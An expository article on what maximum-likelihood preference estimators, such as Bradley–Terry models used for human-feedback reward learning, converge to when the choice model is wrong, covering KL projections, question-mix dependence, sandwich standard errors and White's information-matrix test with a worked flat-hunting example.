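# What preference estimators converge to when their model is wrong

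## Preference models and what it means to recover a parameter

Preference estimation means inferring what people or agents want from what they choose. An analyst collects choices, assumes a rule that connects them to a utility function (which scores each option), and searches for the utility function that best fits the choices. Transport economists apply the method to travellers' choices between bus and car, sports statisticians to match results, and AI developers to human judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better.

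Standard theorems guarantee that the fitted utility function approaches the true one as the data grow, provided that people chose by the assumed rule, which they rarely do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much various kinds of behaviour can reveal about a reward function, but acknowledged that people are unlikely to behave exactly as those results assume. When the assumed rule is wrong, the estimate still approaches a limit, and what matters is whether that limit ranks the options correctly, gives the right rate of trade-off between goods, or at least leads to the right decision.

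### A choice between two flats

Suppose a person looks at pairs of flats and picks one from each pair. Two features describe a flat: its monthly rent in hundreds of euros and the commute in tens of minutes. Write these as a vector x, and let the person's utility be a weighted sum:

u(x) = θ·x = θ₁ × rent + θ₂ × commute

The parameter is the set of weights θ, fixed numbers that the analyst wants to learn. Suppose the true weights θ* are −0.5 per €100 of monthly rent and −0.8 per ten minutes of travel. Flat A costs €900 and is 40 minutes from work, so its utility is −4.5 − 3.2 = −7.7. Flat B costs €1,100 and is 20 minutes away, so its utility is −7.1, and the person prefers it by 0.6. The ratio of the weights is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so ten minutes less on the train is worth €160 a month.

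People do not choose the same way every time, and so the analyst also needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns utilities into observed choices, noise included. The usual one is the logistic choice rule:

P(B over A) = σ(u(B) − u(A)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A utility difference of 0 gives B a 50% chance of being chosen, 0.6 gives 65%, and 3 gives 95%. The curve σ is the link function. Its inverse converts the probability of choosing B into log-odds, which equal the utility difference.

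One way to derive this curve is to assume that the person adds a random error to the utility of each option and picks the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly logistic (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, covers the most common model for pairwise data, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, each item i has a score uᵢ, and i beats j with probability σ(uᵢ − uⱼ). If we define "strengths" γᵢ = e^(uᵢ), this probability equals γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ).

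The flat-hunter's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores θ·x. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use this version to analyse how developers train language models on human feedback. Each option is a prompt together with a response, its features x come from a pre-trained network with the last layer removed, and the reward is θ·x. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the score is a far more flexible function of the text, but the link is still logistic.

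### Fitting the weights

An estimator is a recipe that turns data into a guess at the parameter. The recipe here is maximum likelihood: choose the weights under which the observed choices would have been most probable. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the first flat minus those of the second, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person took the first and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln σ(θ·dᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − σ(θ·dᵢ)) ]

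and the estimate θ̂ is the θ that maximises it. The function is concave, so a search cannot get stuck on a false peak. At a finite maximum the slope is zero, which means Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(θ̂·dᵢ)) dᵢ = 0. In words: the average rent of the flats that the fitted model expects the person to take equals the average rent of the flats the person took, and the same goes for the commute. This holds for any data at all, including choices that no logistic chooser would make.

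The likelihood may have no finite maximum. If one item wins every comparison, raising its score always raises the likelihood, so the estimate grows without bound. For the version with one score per item, Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 condition. Once the analyst has fixed the scores' common level, the maximum is finite and unique exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A small penalty on large scores also keeps the estimates finite.

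### What the choices cannot tell

A parameter is identified if only one value, or one class of equivalent values, fits the population data, meaning the choice frequencies that an infinite sample would reveal. If several non-equivalent values fit, more data cannot distinguish between them.

Adding 10 to the utility of every flat changes no choice probability, because the rule contains only differences. Analysts therefore fix the level by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. That suffices if the comparisons link all the items together. If the person never compares a Lisbon flat with a Porto flat, the utilities in each city can still shift by a separate constant. Similarly, when judges in language-model training compare only responses to the same prompt, the reward can shift by a different amount for every prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026)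 therefore obtains a unique best-fitting reward only after fixing the reward of a reference action. In a model with features, the weight of the floor cannot be recovered if the two flats in every pair are on the same floor.

Choices alone cannot determine the scale of the utilities. If the person's errors are s times as large as before, the chance of choosing B is σ((u(B) − u(A))/s), so doubling both s and all the utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a course text, makes the same point for noise of any distribution. The usual convention, which Zhu and colleagues follow, sets s to 1. The size of θ then measures how large the utility differences are relative to the noise, and doubling θ alone would raise B's chance from 65% to 77%. But a person with doubled weights may care twice as much or make errors half as large, and choices cannot distinguish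 the two. The €160 trade-off is unaffected because it is a ratio of weights.

The noise also makes strength of preference measurable. If a person never errs, they pick B over A every time, which reveals only the order. But if a logistic chooser picks B 65% of the time, the analyst can infer a utility difference of about 0.6. Skalse and colleagues proved a version of this for comparisons between trajectories (sequences of states and actions): noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones do. They add that the result relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise. So the strengths of preference in a fitted utility function come in good part from the link function, which the analyst assumed.

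### The standard guarantee

An estimator is consistent for a given target if its estimates converge to that target as the data grow. In the textbook case, the target is θ*. Suppose that the comparisons are independent draws from one process, that the parameter value θ* in the fitted family reproduces this process exactly (correct specification), that no other value does (identification), and that the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded. Then, under mild smoothness conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to θ*, meaning that the probability that it misses θ* by more than any given margin goes to zero.

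Newey and McFadden's *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* is the standard reference. *DIML* (2026), a paper on inferring the rules of a game from how learning agents play it, gives a short three-step proof for logistic choice.

1. The average loss in the sample (minus the log-likelihood per comparison) approaches its expected value, uniformly over all allowed θ.
2. The expected loss is lowest at θ* and nowhere else.
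3. When a sequence of curves settles uniformly on a limit that has a single lowest point, the lowest points settle there too.

Only step 2 requires the model to be correctly specified. The expected loss at θ exceeds the expected loss at θ* by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and those under θ. This divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another, and is zero only when the two are equal. If the family contains no true θ*, steps 1 and 3 can still hold, and the estimate then converges to the population minimiser, the parameter that minimises the expected loss.

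For a correct linear model with k features and n comparisons, Zhu and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of √(k/n). They measure the error in a norm that gives little weight to directions in which the compared options seldom differ, which causes a problem discussed below. Their bound worsens quickly as the possible utility gaps widen, because a nearly certain choice carries little information. If the number of items grows with the data, each new item adds a parameter, so the classical theorem no longer applies. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove consistency for all scores at once in this setting, with an error bound that depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. All of these results assume the Bradley–Terry model is true.

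### Where the model can be wrong

Misspecification means that no parameter value in the family reproduces the true process. It can happen in several places.

There may be no scalar utility at all. Suppose the person usually takes whichever flat wins on two out of three features: rent, commute and daylight. Three flats can then form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as in rock–paper–scissors, the example Fang and colleagues use. If each of those wins has probability 60%, each log-odds is about 0.41. Bradley–Terry requires the three log-odds to sum to zero around the loop, but here they sum to 1.2. The model is very restrictive even for a small set of options, since with ten flats it has only nine free scores to match 45 pairwise probabilities.

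The noise may instead be Gaussian, as in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is older than Bradley–Terry. The two models' link functions are similar in the middle but differ in the tails. When the utility gap is three standard deviations of the noise, a chooser with Gaussian noise takes the worse flat about once in 740 choices, and one with logistic noise about once in 230.

The utility class may lack a feature. Suppose a person hates street noise, cheap flats tend to be on loud streets, and the analyst recorded only rent and commute. The person turns down many cheap flats, so the fitted model underestimates their dislike of high rent. This mistake overlaps with the previous one, because unrecorded street noise can also be treated as part of the random error, which then varies with rent.

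The analyst may also be wrong about the circumstances of the choice. If the estate agent showed the person only five listings but the analyst believes there were twenty, the analyst will count fifteen unseen flats as rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* names complete knowledge of the menu as a limiting assumption of the choice model it describes. In sequential problems, the analyst also needs to know how actions change the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the case where judges compare trajectories whose underlying states the analyst cannot observe. The analyst has to compute the features from an approximate model of the dynamics, so the features in the likelihood are slightly wrong, as commute times would be if they came from last year's timetable.

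Last, the model can be wrong about how the person plans or picks among good options. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), a question has many correct answers and a demonstrator gives one of them. A natural model assumes the demonstrator is equally likely to give any of the correct answers. Someone who always gives the shortest correct answer is also correct but doesn't fit that model. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour in a sequential problem, is especially prone to this kind of error because it has to assume how well the demonstrator looks ahead.

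### Three targets

With a correct, identified model it hardly matters what "recovering" the parameter means. With a wrong one, three meanings come apart.

One target is best prediction, where the fitted choice probabilities are as close to the true ones as the family allows. Maximum likelihood aims at this target. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the true choice probabilities on the pairs that occur in the data whenever the fitted scores can represent them. Otherwise it converges to a KL projection, the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Maximum likelihood therefore almost always reaches this target, but it is harder to judge how useful the result is.

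Another possible target is the person's true preferences, up to equivalence. Nobody can recover the constant, so it is sensible to ask only for a class of utility functions that agree on what matters. Depending on the use, this class can be wide (the same ranking of flats) or narrow (the same trade-offs, or the same utility differences). A ranking is enough to pick among known flats, but choosing between a sure 30-minute commute and a gamble on 10 or 60 minutes requires utility differences. Under a test from Skalse and colleagues, data suffice for a purpose if any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish give the same answer for that purpose. This target does not exist for the person with cyclic preferences, who has no true utility function.

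The remaining target is good decisions. Zhu and colleagues measure it by the shortfall: the true utility of the best option minus the true utility of the option that looks best under the fitted model, averaged over the situations that arise. A fit can predict badly and still score perfectly here. Double both of the flat-hunter's weights and the predicted probabilities are off, yet no flat changes its rank. (It would matter if someone then added this person's utility to a flatmate's.)

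Fitting a restricted model by maximum likelihood can also lead an agent to the wrong decision. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an example with world models, which are learned predictors of what an action will lead to. Each of two actions produces one bit that is the reward and d irrelevant bits, and the restricted model must assign a single rate to all the bits of an action. If the reward bit is 1 with probability q and each of the others is 1 with probability m, the fitted rate converges to (q + dm)/(1 + d). Suppose there are nine irrelevant bits, with q = 0.75 and m = 0.25 for the first action and q = 0.25 and m = 0.75 for the second. The fitted rates are then 0.30 and 0.70, so the agent takes the worse action. Fitting the same model to the reward bit alone gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent chooses correctly. The example has no human chooser, but the same problem can arise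 in any restricted family when most of the likelihood comes from things that don't affect the decision.

A correctly specified model does not guarantee good decisions either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, yet choosing the action with the highest maximum likelihood reward still loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. Their error bound is weak in directions that the comparisons barely cover, and the action that looks best may lie in one of them. Penalizing poorly covered actions fixes this example, so the loss comes from thin coverage rather than a wrong model. The following sections cover errors in the model itself and explain which of the three targets can still be recovered under each.

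## What a misspecified estimator converges to

When the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the population minimiser of the loss. For maximum likelihood, this is the KL projection, which minimises the average divergence over the questions the analyst asked. Two analysts who study the same person with the same wrong model can therefore converge to different answers if they ask different questions.

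### Empirical and expected loss

An M-estimator minimises an average loss over the data. (The M, as Newey and McFadden explain, stands for "maximum-likelihood-like".) Let z₁, …, zₙ be the observations and ℓ(θ; z) the loss that the parameter θ incurs on observation z. The analyst can calculate the empirical loss

Lₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

and the estimate θ̂ₙ is the θ that makes it smallest. The expected loss

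L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)]

is the average that the same θ would incur over an infinite sample from the true process. Let θ† denote the lowest point of L, the population minimiser, as distinct from the true weights θ*.

In maximum likelihood, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Let p be the true distribution and f_θ the distribution under the model. Adding and subtracting ln p(z) splits the expected loss in two:

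L(θ) = E[−ln f_θ(z)] = E[−ln p(z)] + E[ln(p(z)/f_θ(z))]

The first term is the entropy of the true process, which is how unpredictable the data would be even to someone who knew the process. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model. Because the first term does not depend on θ, the θ that minimises the expected loss also minimises the divergence, whether or not the family contains p. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the result this way and calls the distribution at θ† the KL projection of the truth onto the model.

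As an example, the notes fit an exponential distribution, whose one parameter is a rate. The maximum likelihood estimate of the rate is one divided by the sample mean. If the data are waiting times with a mean of five minutes, the estimate converges to 1/5 per minute, whatever the shape of their distribution. The fitted distribution then has the correct mean, but its other properties may all be wrong.

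In choice data, an observation consists of a question and an answer, and the model gives probabilities only for the answer. Let w(d) be the comparison distribution, here the share of comparisons in which the two flats differ by d, and let p(d) be the true probability that the person takes the first flat. Then

L(θ) = constant + Σ_d w(d) · KL(p(d) ‖ σ(θ·d))

where KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

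The weights w(d) depend on how the pairs were picked, not on what the person wants. The divergence also penalises errors near 0 or 1 much more than errors of the same size in the middle of the range. If the true probability is 73% and the model gives 64%, the divergence is 0.019. If the true probability is 1% and the model gives 0.1%, it is 0.014, nearly as large for an error of less than one percentage point. A maximum likelihood fit will therefore give up considerable accuracy in the middle of the range to avoid being nearly certain and wrong.

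### The convergence theorem

For any fixed θ, the law of large numbers makes Lₙ(θ) approach L(θ). But θ̂ₙ isn't fixed. It moves with the sample, and it might chase places where Lₙ happens to lie far below L. A theorem in van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*, which lecture notes from the University of Washington restate, gives conditions that rule this out. The estimate θ̂ₙ converges in probability to θ† if:

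1. The largest gap between Lₙ(θ) and L(θ), over all allowed θ, goes to zero (uniform convergence).
2. Outside any small ball around θ†, the expected loss stays above L(θ†) by some fixed margin (a well-separated minimum).
3. The empirical loss at θ̂ₙ exceeds the empirical loss at θ† by at most an amount that vanishes as the data grow.

None of these conditions mentions a true parameter. The proof is short. Call the largest gap in condition 1 Δₙ, and suppose for simplicity that θ̂ₙ minimises Lₙ exactly. Then

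L(θ̂ₙ) ≤ Lₙ(θ̂ₙ) + Δₙ ≤ Lₙ(θ†) + Δₙ ≤ L(θ†) + 2Δₙ

The outer inequalities hold because the two losses never differ by more than Δₙ, and the middle one holds because no parameter has a lower empirical loss than θ̂ₙ. So the expected loss at the estimate is within 2Δₙ of its minimum. By condition 2, for any distance ε > 0 there is a margin η > 0 such that every θ at least ε away from θ† has an expected loss of at least L(θ†) + η. The estimate must therefore be less than ε from θ† whenever 2Δₙ is smaller than η. The probability of this goes to one because Δₙ goes to zero.

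Many textbooks replace condition 2 with assumptions that are easier to check. Chernozhukov (2007), in *Nonlinear Econometric Analysis*, assumes that L is continuous with a unique minimum and that the parameter set is compact (for a set of weights, closed and bounded). On such a set, a continuous function with one lowest point cannot get arbitrarily close to its minimum value far from that point. Uniform convergence is the more awkward condition. UC San Diego's *Mathematical Statistics* says that it is often stronger than consistency requires and not always easy to check.

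The loss in the flat-hunter's model is convex in θ, so a finite and unique θ† is enough for the estimator to converge to θ†, without compactness or uniform convergence over all weights. Convex functions that converge at every point also converge uniformly on every bounded ball. If a convex function is higher everywhere on the surface of a ball than at the centre, it is also higher than at the centre everywhere outside the ball.

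Condition 3 is the hard one to meet for a neural network, because its loss is not convex. Newey and McFadden stress that the consistency results concern the global optimum, whereas many search algorithms may stop at a local one. Their example is estimating the location of a Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with very heavy tails), where the slope of the likelihood is zero at many points even in large samples. They advise starting the search from several places and keeping the best result. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, points out that in some models the global maximum of the likelihood is inconsistent, while a local maximum works well. For a reward model with billions of weights, nobody can easily verify that training has come close to the global minimum, and if it hasn't, the fit need not be near the KL projection.

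The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If the loss is smooth and some further conditions hold, the estimate's distance from θ† shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the estimates are approximately normally distributed around θ†, with a spread given by the sandwich covariance.

### Fisher to White

R. A. Fisher outlined the large-sample theory of maximum likelihood in the 1920s, and Newey and McFadden call Wald's 1949 consistency theorem the prototype for this kind of result. This classical theory assumed that the true distribution belongs to the fitted family. According to White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), Berk and Huber were apparently the first to ask, independently, what happens without that assumption. Berk took a Bayesian approach and mentioned the connection to information theory in passing. In 1967, Huber gave very general conditions under which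 the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even though the model is wrong.

White put these results into one framework and centered it on the information-theoretic interpretation. He asked whether the estimate converges, whether its limit means anything, whether the estimate is approximately normal around that limit, and whether one can tell from the data that the model is wrong. He concluded that the limit exists but may or may not equal the parameter the analyst cares about.

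In a 1994 book, White extended the theory to observations that depend on each other and differ in distribution. Reviewing the book in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, Shalizi notes that some forms of misspecification prevent convergence even to the best approximation. Preference data can violate the theory's conditions for convergence in several ways.

### Ties and runaway weights

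Some ties for the lowest expected loss are harmless, such as those between utility functions that differ only by a constant. Ties between parameters with different meanings are worse, and a wrong model can create them even when the questions cover every feature.

Suppose an analyst assumes that each person cares about only one feature, and so fits either a rent weight or a commute weight. The person answering the questions cares equally about both, and the two features vary in the same way across the questions. The best rent-only model and the best commute-only model then have the same expected loss. In any given sample, one fits slightly better by chance and becomes the estimate. As answers accumulate, the better-fitting model keeps changing, so the analyst concludes that the person cares only about rent, then only about the commute, then only about rent again.

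The estimate's expected loss still converges here, and the estimate gets ever closer to one or other of the tied minimisers. So the analyst can rely on any conclusion that all the minimisers share. In this example they share very little. Both models rank a flat higher if it is both cheaper and closer to work, but their rankings differ whenever the cheaper flat is farther away.

The minimum may also lie at infinity. If nobody ever takes a flat without running water when the alternative has it, no finite weight on running water is best, even in an infinite sample, where the pattern can't be due to luck as it might be in a small one. If the analyst caps the weight, the estimate converges to the cap. The analyst can instead add a penalty of λ times the squared weight. If running water is the only difference between the flats in each pair, the estimate then converges to about 2.8 with λ = 0.01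 and about 4.7 with λ = 0.001. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) accordingly treats each penalty size as defining its own target.

All these fits correctly rank water above no water. None of them shows how much rent the water is worth, because a setting the analyst chose determines the weight. A little noise makes the weight finite but no more meaningful. If people click on the wrong flat one time in a thousand, the log-odds are ln 999, or about 6.9, which measures how often people misclick.

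### Two commute gaps

Even when all the conditions hold, the limit can depend on which questions the analyst asks. Suppose an analyst shows a person pairs of flats with the same rent. The nearer flat is always 20 minutes from work, and the other is either 10 or 30 minutes farther. Let x be the gap in tens of minutes, so x is 1 or 3. The person chooses the nearer flat with log-odds of 1.0 at the small gap and 1.5 at the large one (probabilities of 73% and 82%). The first ten extra minutes bother this person twice as much as the next twenty.

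The analyst fits logit(p) = θx, a straight line through the origin. The small gap calls for θ = 1.0 and the large one for θ = 0.5, so no single value fits both. If a share w of the comparisons has the small gap, the expected loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

w · (0.731 − σ(θ)) + (1 − w) · 3 · (0.818 − σ(3θ)) = 0

Each bracket contains the true probability minus the fitted one. The factor 3 appears because changing θ moves the log-odds three times as far at the large gap.

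With equal numbers of both comparisons, the solution is θ† ≈ 0.57. The model then underestimates the probability by about nine percentage points at the small gap and overestimates it by about three at the large gap. The two errors balance because the large-gap error is multiplied by 3. With nine small gaps for every large one, the solution is θ† ≈ 0.83.

| Share of small gaps | θ† | Fitted probability, 10 minutes (true: 73%) | Fitted probability, 30 minutes (true: 82%) |
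|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 0.83 | 70% | 92% |
| 50% | 0.57 | 64% | 85% |
| 10% | 0.51 | 62% | 82% |
| 0% | 0.50 | 62% | 82% |

The person is the same in every row. More data would not make the analysts' estimates agree, because each estimate would converge to a different limit.

The estimated trade-off between time and money also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the analyst adds pairs that differ only in rent, and that the model is right about those, with a weight of −0.5 per €100. The likelihood splits into a rent part and a commute part, so the rent weight converges to −0.5 whatever the mix. The estimated value of avoiding ten minutes of commuting is then €115 a month under the equal mix and €166 under the nine-to-one mix. The person would actually pay €200 a month to avoid the first ten extra minutes and €300 to avoid all thirty, an average of €100 per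 ten minutes. Both estimates fall between €100 and €200.

If the model were correct, for example with true log-odds of 0.7 and 2.1, both brackets would be zero at θ = 0.7, so the solution would not depend on w.

### When the target depends on the questions

Buja and colleagues turn this contrast into a definition that covers every kind of regression. They treat an estimator's target as a function of how answers depend on questions and how often each question occurs. They call the target well-specified if changing how often each question occurs leaves it unchanged, excluding sets of questions that cannot identify the parameter. If a single θ minimises the expected loss at each question separately, it also minimises the average over any mix of questions. A correct model has such a θ under maximum likelihood, so the target of maximum likelihood is well-specified whenever the model is correct.

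An estimator can sometimes pass with a wrong model. In least-squares regression, the slopes are well-specified if the average response is linear in the features, however odd the noise around that average may be. The logistic choice model allows no such leeway. For an estimator that sets an average slope to zero, Buja and colleagues show that the target is well-specified exactly when one θ makes the expected slope zero at every question. For binary choices, this means

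(p(d) − σ(θ·d)) · d = 0 for every d

and so the fitted probability must be exactly right for every pair of flats that differ. Any error in the fitted curve therefore makes the weights depend on which pairs the analyst shows.

Textbooks commonly treat the features in a regression as fixed and ignore the distribution they came from. This is harmless when the model is correct, because that distribution then carries no information about the parameters. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls the practice perilous under misspecification.

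As a result, studies may disagree for reasons unrelated to the people in them. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) suggests this as a possible source of the "parameter heterogeneity" that researchers find when they pool studies. A reader can easily see that two studies covered different ranges of a single feature, but when there are many features, the studies may differ in how the features vary together, which a published table of averages won't show.

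The same paper warns that a wrong model appears to fit better over a narrow range. An analyst who asked only about ten-minute gaps would find θ = 1.0 and a perfect fit, but would then predict 95% for a thirty-minute gap, where the true value is 82%.

An analyst can check for misspecification by reweighting the data. If the model is right, giving some questions more weight than others does not change the target, as long as the weights depend only on the questions. Buja and colleagues centre a bell-shaped weight on one part of a feature's range, refit, then move the weight along and refit again. When they applied this to counts of homeless people across districts of Los Angeles, the coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high. A single coefficient for the whole city would hide this change of sign. A constant coefficient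 would not have proved the model right, because the method checks only the weightings that the analyst tries. In the commute example, fitting each gap separately gives 1.0 and 0.5, which reveals the error.

In Buja and colleagues' framework, regressions with and without a variable have different targets, neither of which is the true one, so such a discrepancy does not mean that leaving the variable out biased the estimate. They restrict this view to describing associations, as opposed to causes, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But preference estimation usually aims at something that exists before anyone asks a question. Knowing that €115 and €166 are both correct answers to different questions does not help the flat-hunter decide whether a ten-minute shorter commute justifies €150 more in rent.

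### When the estimates choose the questions

So far the mix of questions has been fixed. In practice, an analyst often uses the current estimate to decide what to ask next. Chess tournaments may pair players with similar ratings, and chatbot developers may ask judges to compare responses from a model trained on an earlier round of judgments. The observations are then not independent draws from one process, and the empirical loss may have no fixed expected loss to converge to.

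A drifting mix of questions does limited damage when the model is correct. The same θ* fits every question, so the estimate still converges to θ* as long as the questions keep covering all the features. When the model is wrong, the estimate and the mix of questions affect each other.

Suppose the analyst with the two commute gaps wants to avoid wasting questions. If the current model gives the predicted answer at the large gap a probability above 90%, the analyst asks that question one time in ten. Otherwise, the analyst asks it nine times in ten. The 90% threshold corresponds to θ = 0.73.

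An analyst whose first large batch consists mostly of small gaps gets an estimate near 0.83. At that value, the model predicts that the person will take the nearer flat 92% of the time when the gap is large, so the analyst rarely asks about large gaps. An analyst whose first large batch consists mostly of large gaps gets an estimate near 0.51, at which the model predicts 82%, and keeps asking about them. Both analysts use the same rule with the same person, but their estimates will almost certainly stay near these values even with unlimited data. The first analyst is also overconfident about large gaps, since the person takes the nearer flat only 82% of the time.

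### What "best approximating" promises

Geyer describes the limit as the best approximation to the truth possible within the assumed model. It is best in the sense that no other member of the family would have a lower expected log loss on further questions from the same mix. That is useful for predicting more answers of the same kind.

Converging to the best approximation doesn't guarantee that the approximation is good, and a small loss doesn't guarantee that the weights are meaningful. In the equal mix of commute gaps, the best model has an expected loss of 0.540 per comparison, compared with 0.529 for someone who knew the true probabilities and 0.693 for someone who gave every answer a probability of 50%. By this measure the straight line is almost perfect, yet its weight can be anything from 0.5 to 1.0 depending on the mix. The fitted model also isn't guaranteed to be the best approximation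 for other mixes, including the choices the person will face later.

Even the ranking may be wrong. Suppose that, in a building without a lift, a person prefers the first floor to the ground floor with log-odds of 1.0, and the ground floor to the third with log-odds of 0.5. The analyst fits a model in which utility is the floor number multiplied by a single weight. If the comparisons are split evenly between the two pairs, the weight converges to about −0.05, and the model recommends the ground floor. If nine in ten are between the first floor and the ground floor, the weight converges to about 0.40, and the model recommends the third floor, which the person likes least. No mix of these two comparisons leads the model to recommend the first floor, which the person likes best.

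## Standard errors and posteriors when the model is wrong

Analysts usually turn the standard error of each fitted weight into a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. In large samples, about 95% of these intervals contain the true weight if the model is correct. The usual formula generally gives the wrong standard error when the model is wrong. The sandwich covariance corrects this, but the corrected interval is for the weight in the population minimiser θ†, which may be far from the person's true weight. Bayesian posteriors have the same two problems.

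### The sandwich covariance

Take a single parameter. Write ℓ′ and ℓ″ for the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to θ, and Lₙ′ and Lₙ″ for their averages over the sample. The slope of the empirical loss is zero at the estimate θ̂. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the slope as a straight line near θ†, gives

0 = Lₙ′(θ̂) ≈ Lₙ′(θ†) + Lₙ″(θ†)(θ̂ − θ†)

and therefore

√n(θ̂ − θ†) ≈ −√n Lₙ′(θ†) / Lₙ″(θ†)

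The numerator contains an average of n independent slopes. Each slope has expected value zero because θ† minimizes the expected loss. By the central limit theorem, √n Lₙ′(θ†) is therefore approximately normal with mean zero and variance V = Var[ℓ′(θ†; z)]. The denominator approaches the expected curvature, J = E[ℓ″(θ†; z)], so the estimate is approximately normal around θ† with variance V/(nJ²).

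With several parameters, V is the covariance matrix of the slopes and J the matrix of expected second derivatives, and the result becomes

Cov(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) J⁻¹ V J⁻¹

The name comes from the shape of the formula: Geyer compares V to ham between two slices of bread. Analysts estimate both matrices from the sample, using θ̂ in place of θ†. If each person answers many questions, analysts should first add up each person's slopes, because one person's answers are rarely independent of each other.

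The two matrices are equal when the model is correct. The probabilities f_θ(z) sum to one for every θ, so the derivatives of that sum are zero. With ℓ = −ln f_θ, the first derivative gives Σ f_θ ℓ′ = 0 and the second gives Σ f_θ (ℓ″ − ℓ′²) = 0. So the expected squared slope equals the expected curvature if f_θ generated the data. Then J⁻¹VJ⁻¹ reduces to J⁻¹, the formula most software uses by default. If some other process generated the data, the expectations use different probabilities and the two matrices generally differ.

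When the model is wrong, the usual standard error may be too small or too large. In Stanford's example of an exponential distribution fitted to waiting times, the sandwich standard error is the usual one multiplied by s/x̄, the standard deviation of the waits divided by their mean. This ratio is 1 for an exponential distribution. If buses bunch together, so that waits average five minutes with a standard deviation of ten, the usual standard error is half what it should be. It is twice what it should be if the buses run regularly and the standard deviation is 2.5 minutes with the same average.

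Both errors appear in the regression that *Models as Approximations I* fits to the Los Angeles homelessness data. Switching to the sandwich raises the standard error on the share of industrial buildings from 0.32 to 0.59, which moves the estimate from 2.8 standard errors away from zero to 1.5 and makes the effect doubtful. The standard error on median income falls from 0.19 to 0.11. The bootstrap, which redraws whole observations from the sample at random and refits the model each time, gives standard errors within 6% of the sandwich. But the sandwich needs a large sample, is less precise than the usual formula when the model is correct, and is highly sensitive to extreme observations.

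For the logistic choice model with one feature, the two quantities are

V = Σ_d w(d) [p(d)(1 − p(d)) + (p(d) − σ(θ†d))²] d²

J = Σ_d w(d) σ(θ†d)(1 − σ(θ†d)) d²

The first term in V comes from the noise in the person's answers. The second comes from the random draw of questions, and it is zero when the model is correct. Buja and colleagues show that all regressions have these two sources of variation. Suppose a person's ratings of flats contain no noise but follow a curve. Straight lines fitted to two random samples of flats will still have different slopes.

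In the earlier example with two commute gaps in equal numbers, θ† is 0.573, J is 0.695 and V is 0.778. The draw of questions contributes 0.008 of V. With 10,000 comparisons, the usual standard error is 0.0120 and the sandwich standard error is 0.0127. A typical 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.60, which excludes both the weight that fits the person's choices at the small gap (1.0) and the weight that fits them at the large gap (0.5).

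### The information-matrix test

White's information-matrix test uses the equality of V and J to test the model. If the model is correct, both matrices equal the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much an observation reveals about the parameter. The analyst estimates both matrices at θ̂ and compares the differences between corresponding entries with their sampling error. Under a correct model, the squared differences, suitably standardised, approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each non-redundant entry compared.

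For the one-feature choice model, this means checking whether the average of (yᵢ − σ(θ̂dᵢ))(1 − 2σ(θ̂dᵢ))dᵢ² is close to zero. In the commute example, the population value of this average is 0.083, and about 360 comparisons would give the test an 80% chance of rejecting the model at the 5% level.

The analyst cannot tell from a rejection which assumption failed, and a wrong model can still pass the test. With three different commute gaps, the errors in the fitted probabilities can cancel both in the equation that determines θ† and in the difference between V and J. The test then has no power, however much data the analyst collects.

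*Models as Approximations I* gives a test of whether the usual standard error is safe for a single coefficient in a linear regression. The test compares the difference between the two standard errors with the differences that would arise from randomly reshuffling the data. In the Los Angeles regression, the difference is statistically significant only for the coefficient on industrial buildings.

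### Freedman's objection

The statistician David Freedman attacked the routine use of the sandwich estimator in a 2006 article, *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”*. He argued that the sandwich hardly helps when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. He also argued that if the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may get the variance right, but the parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics. He saw no clear reason for applied researchers to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

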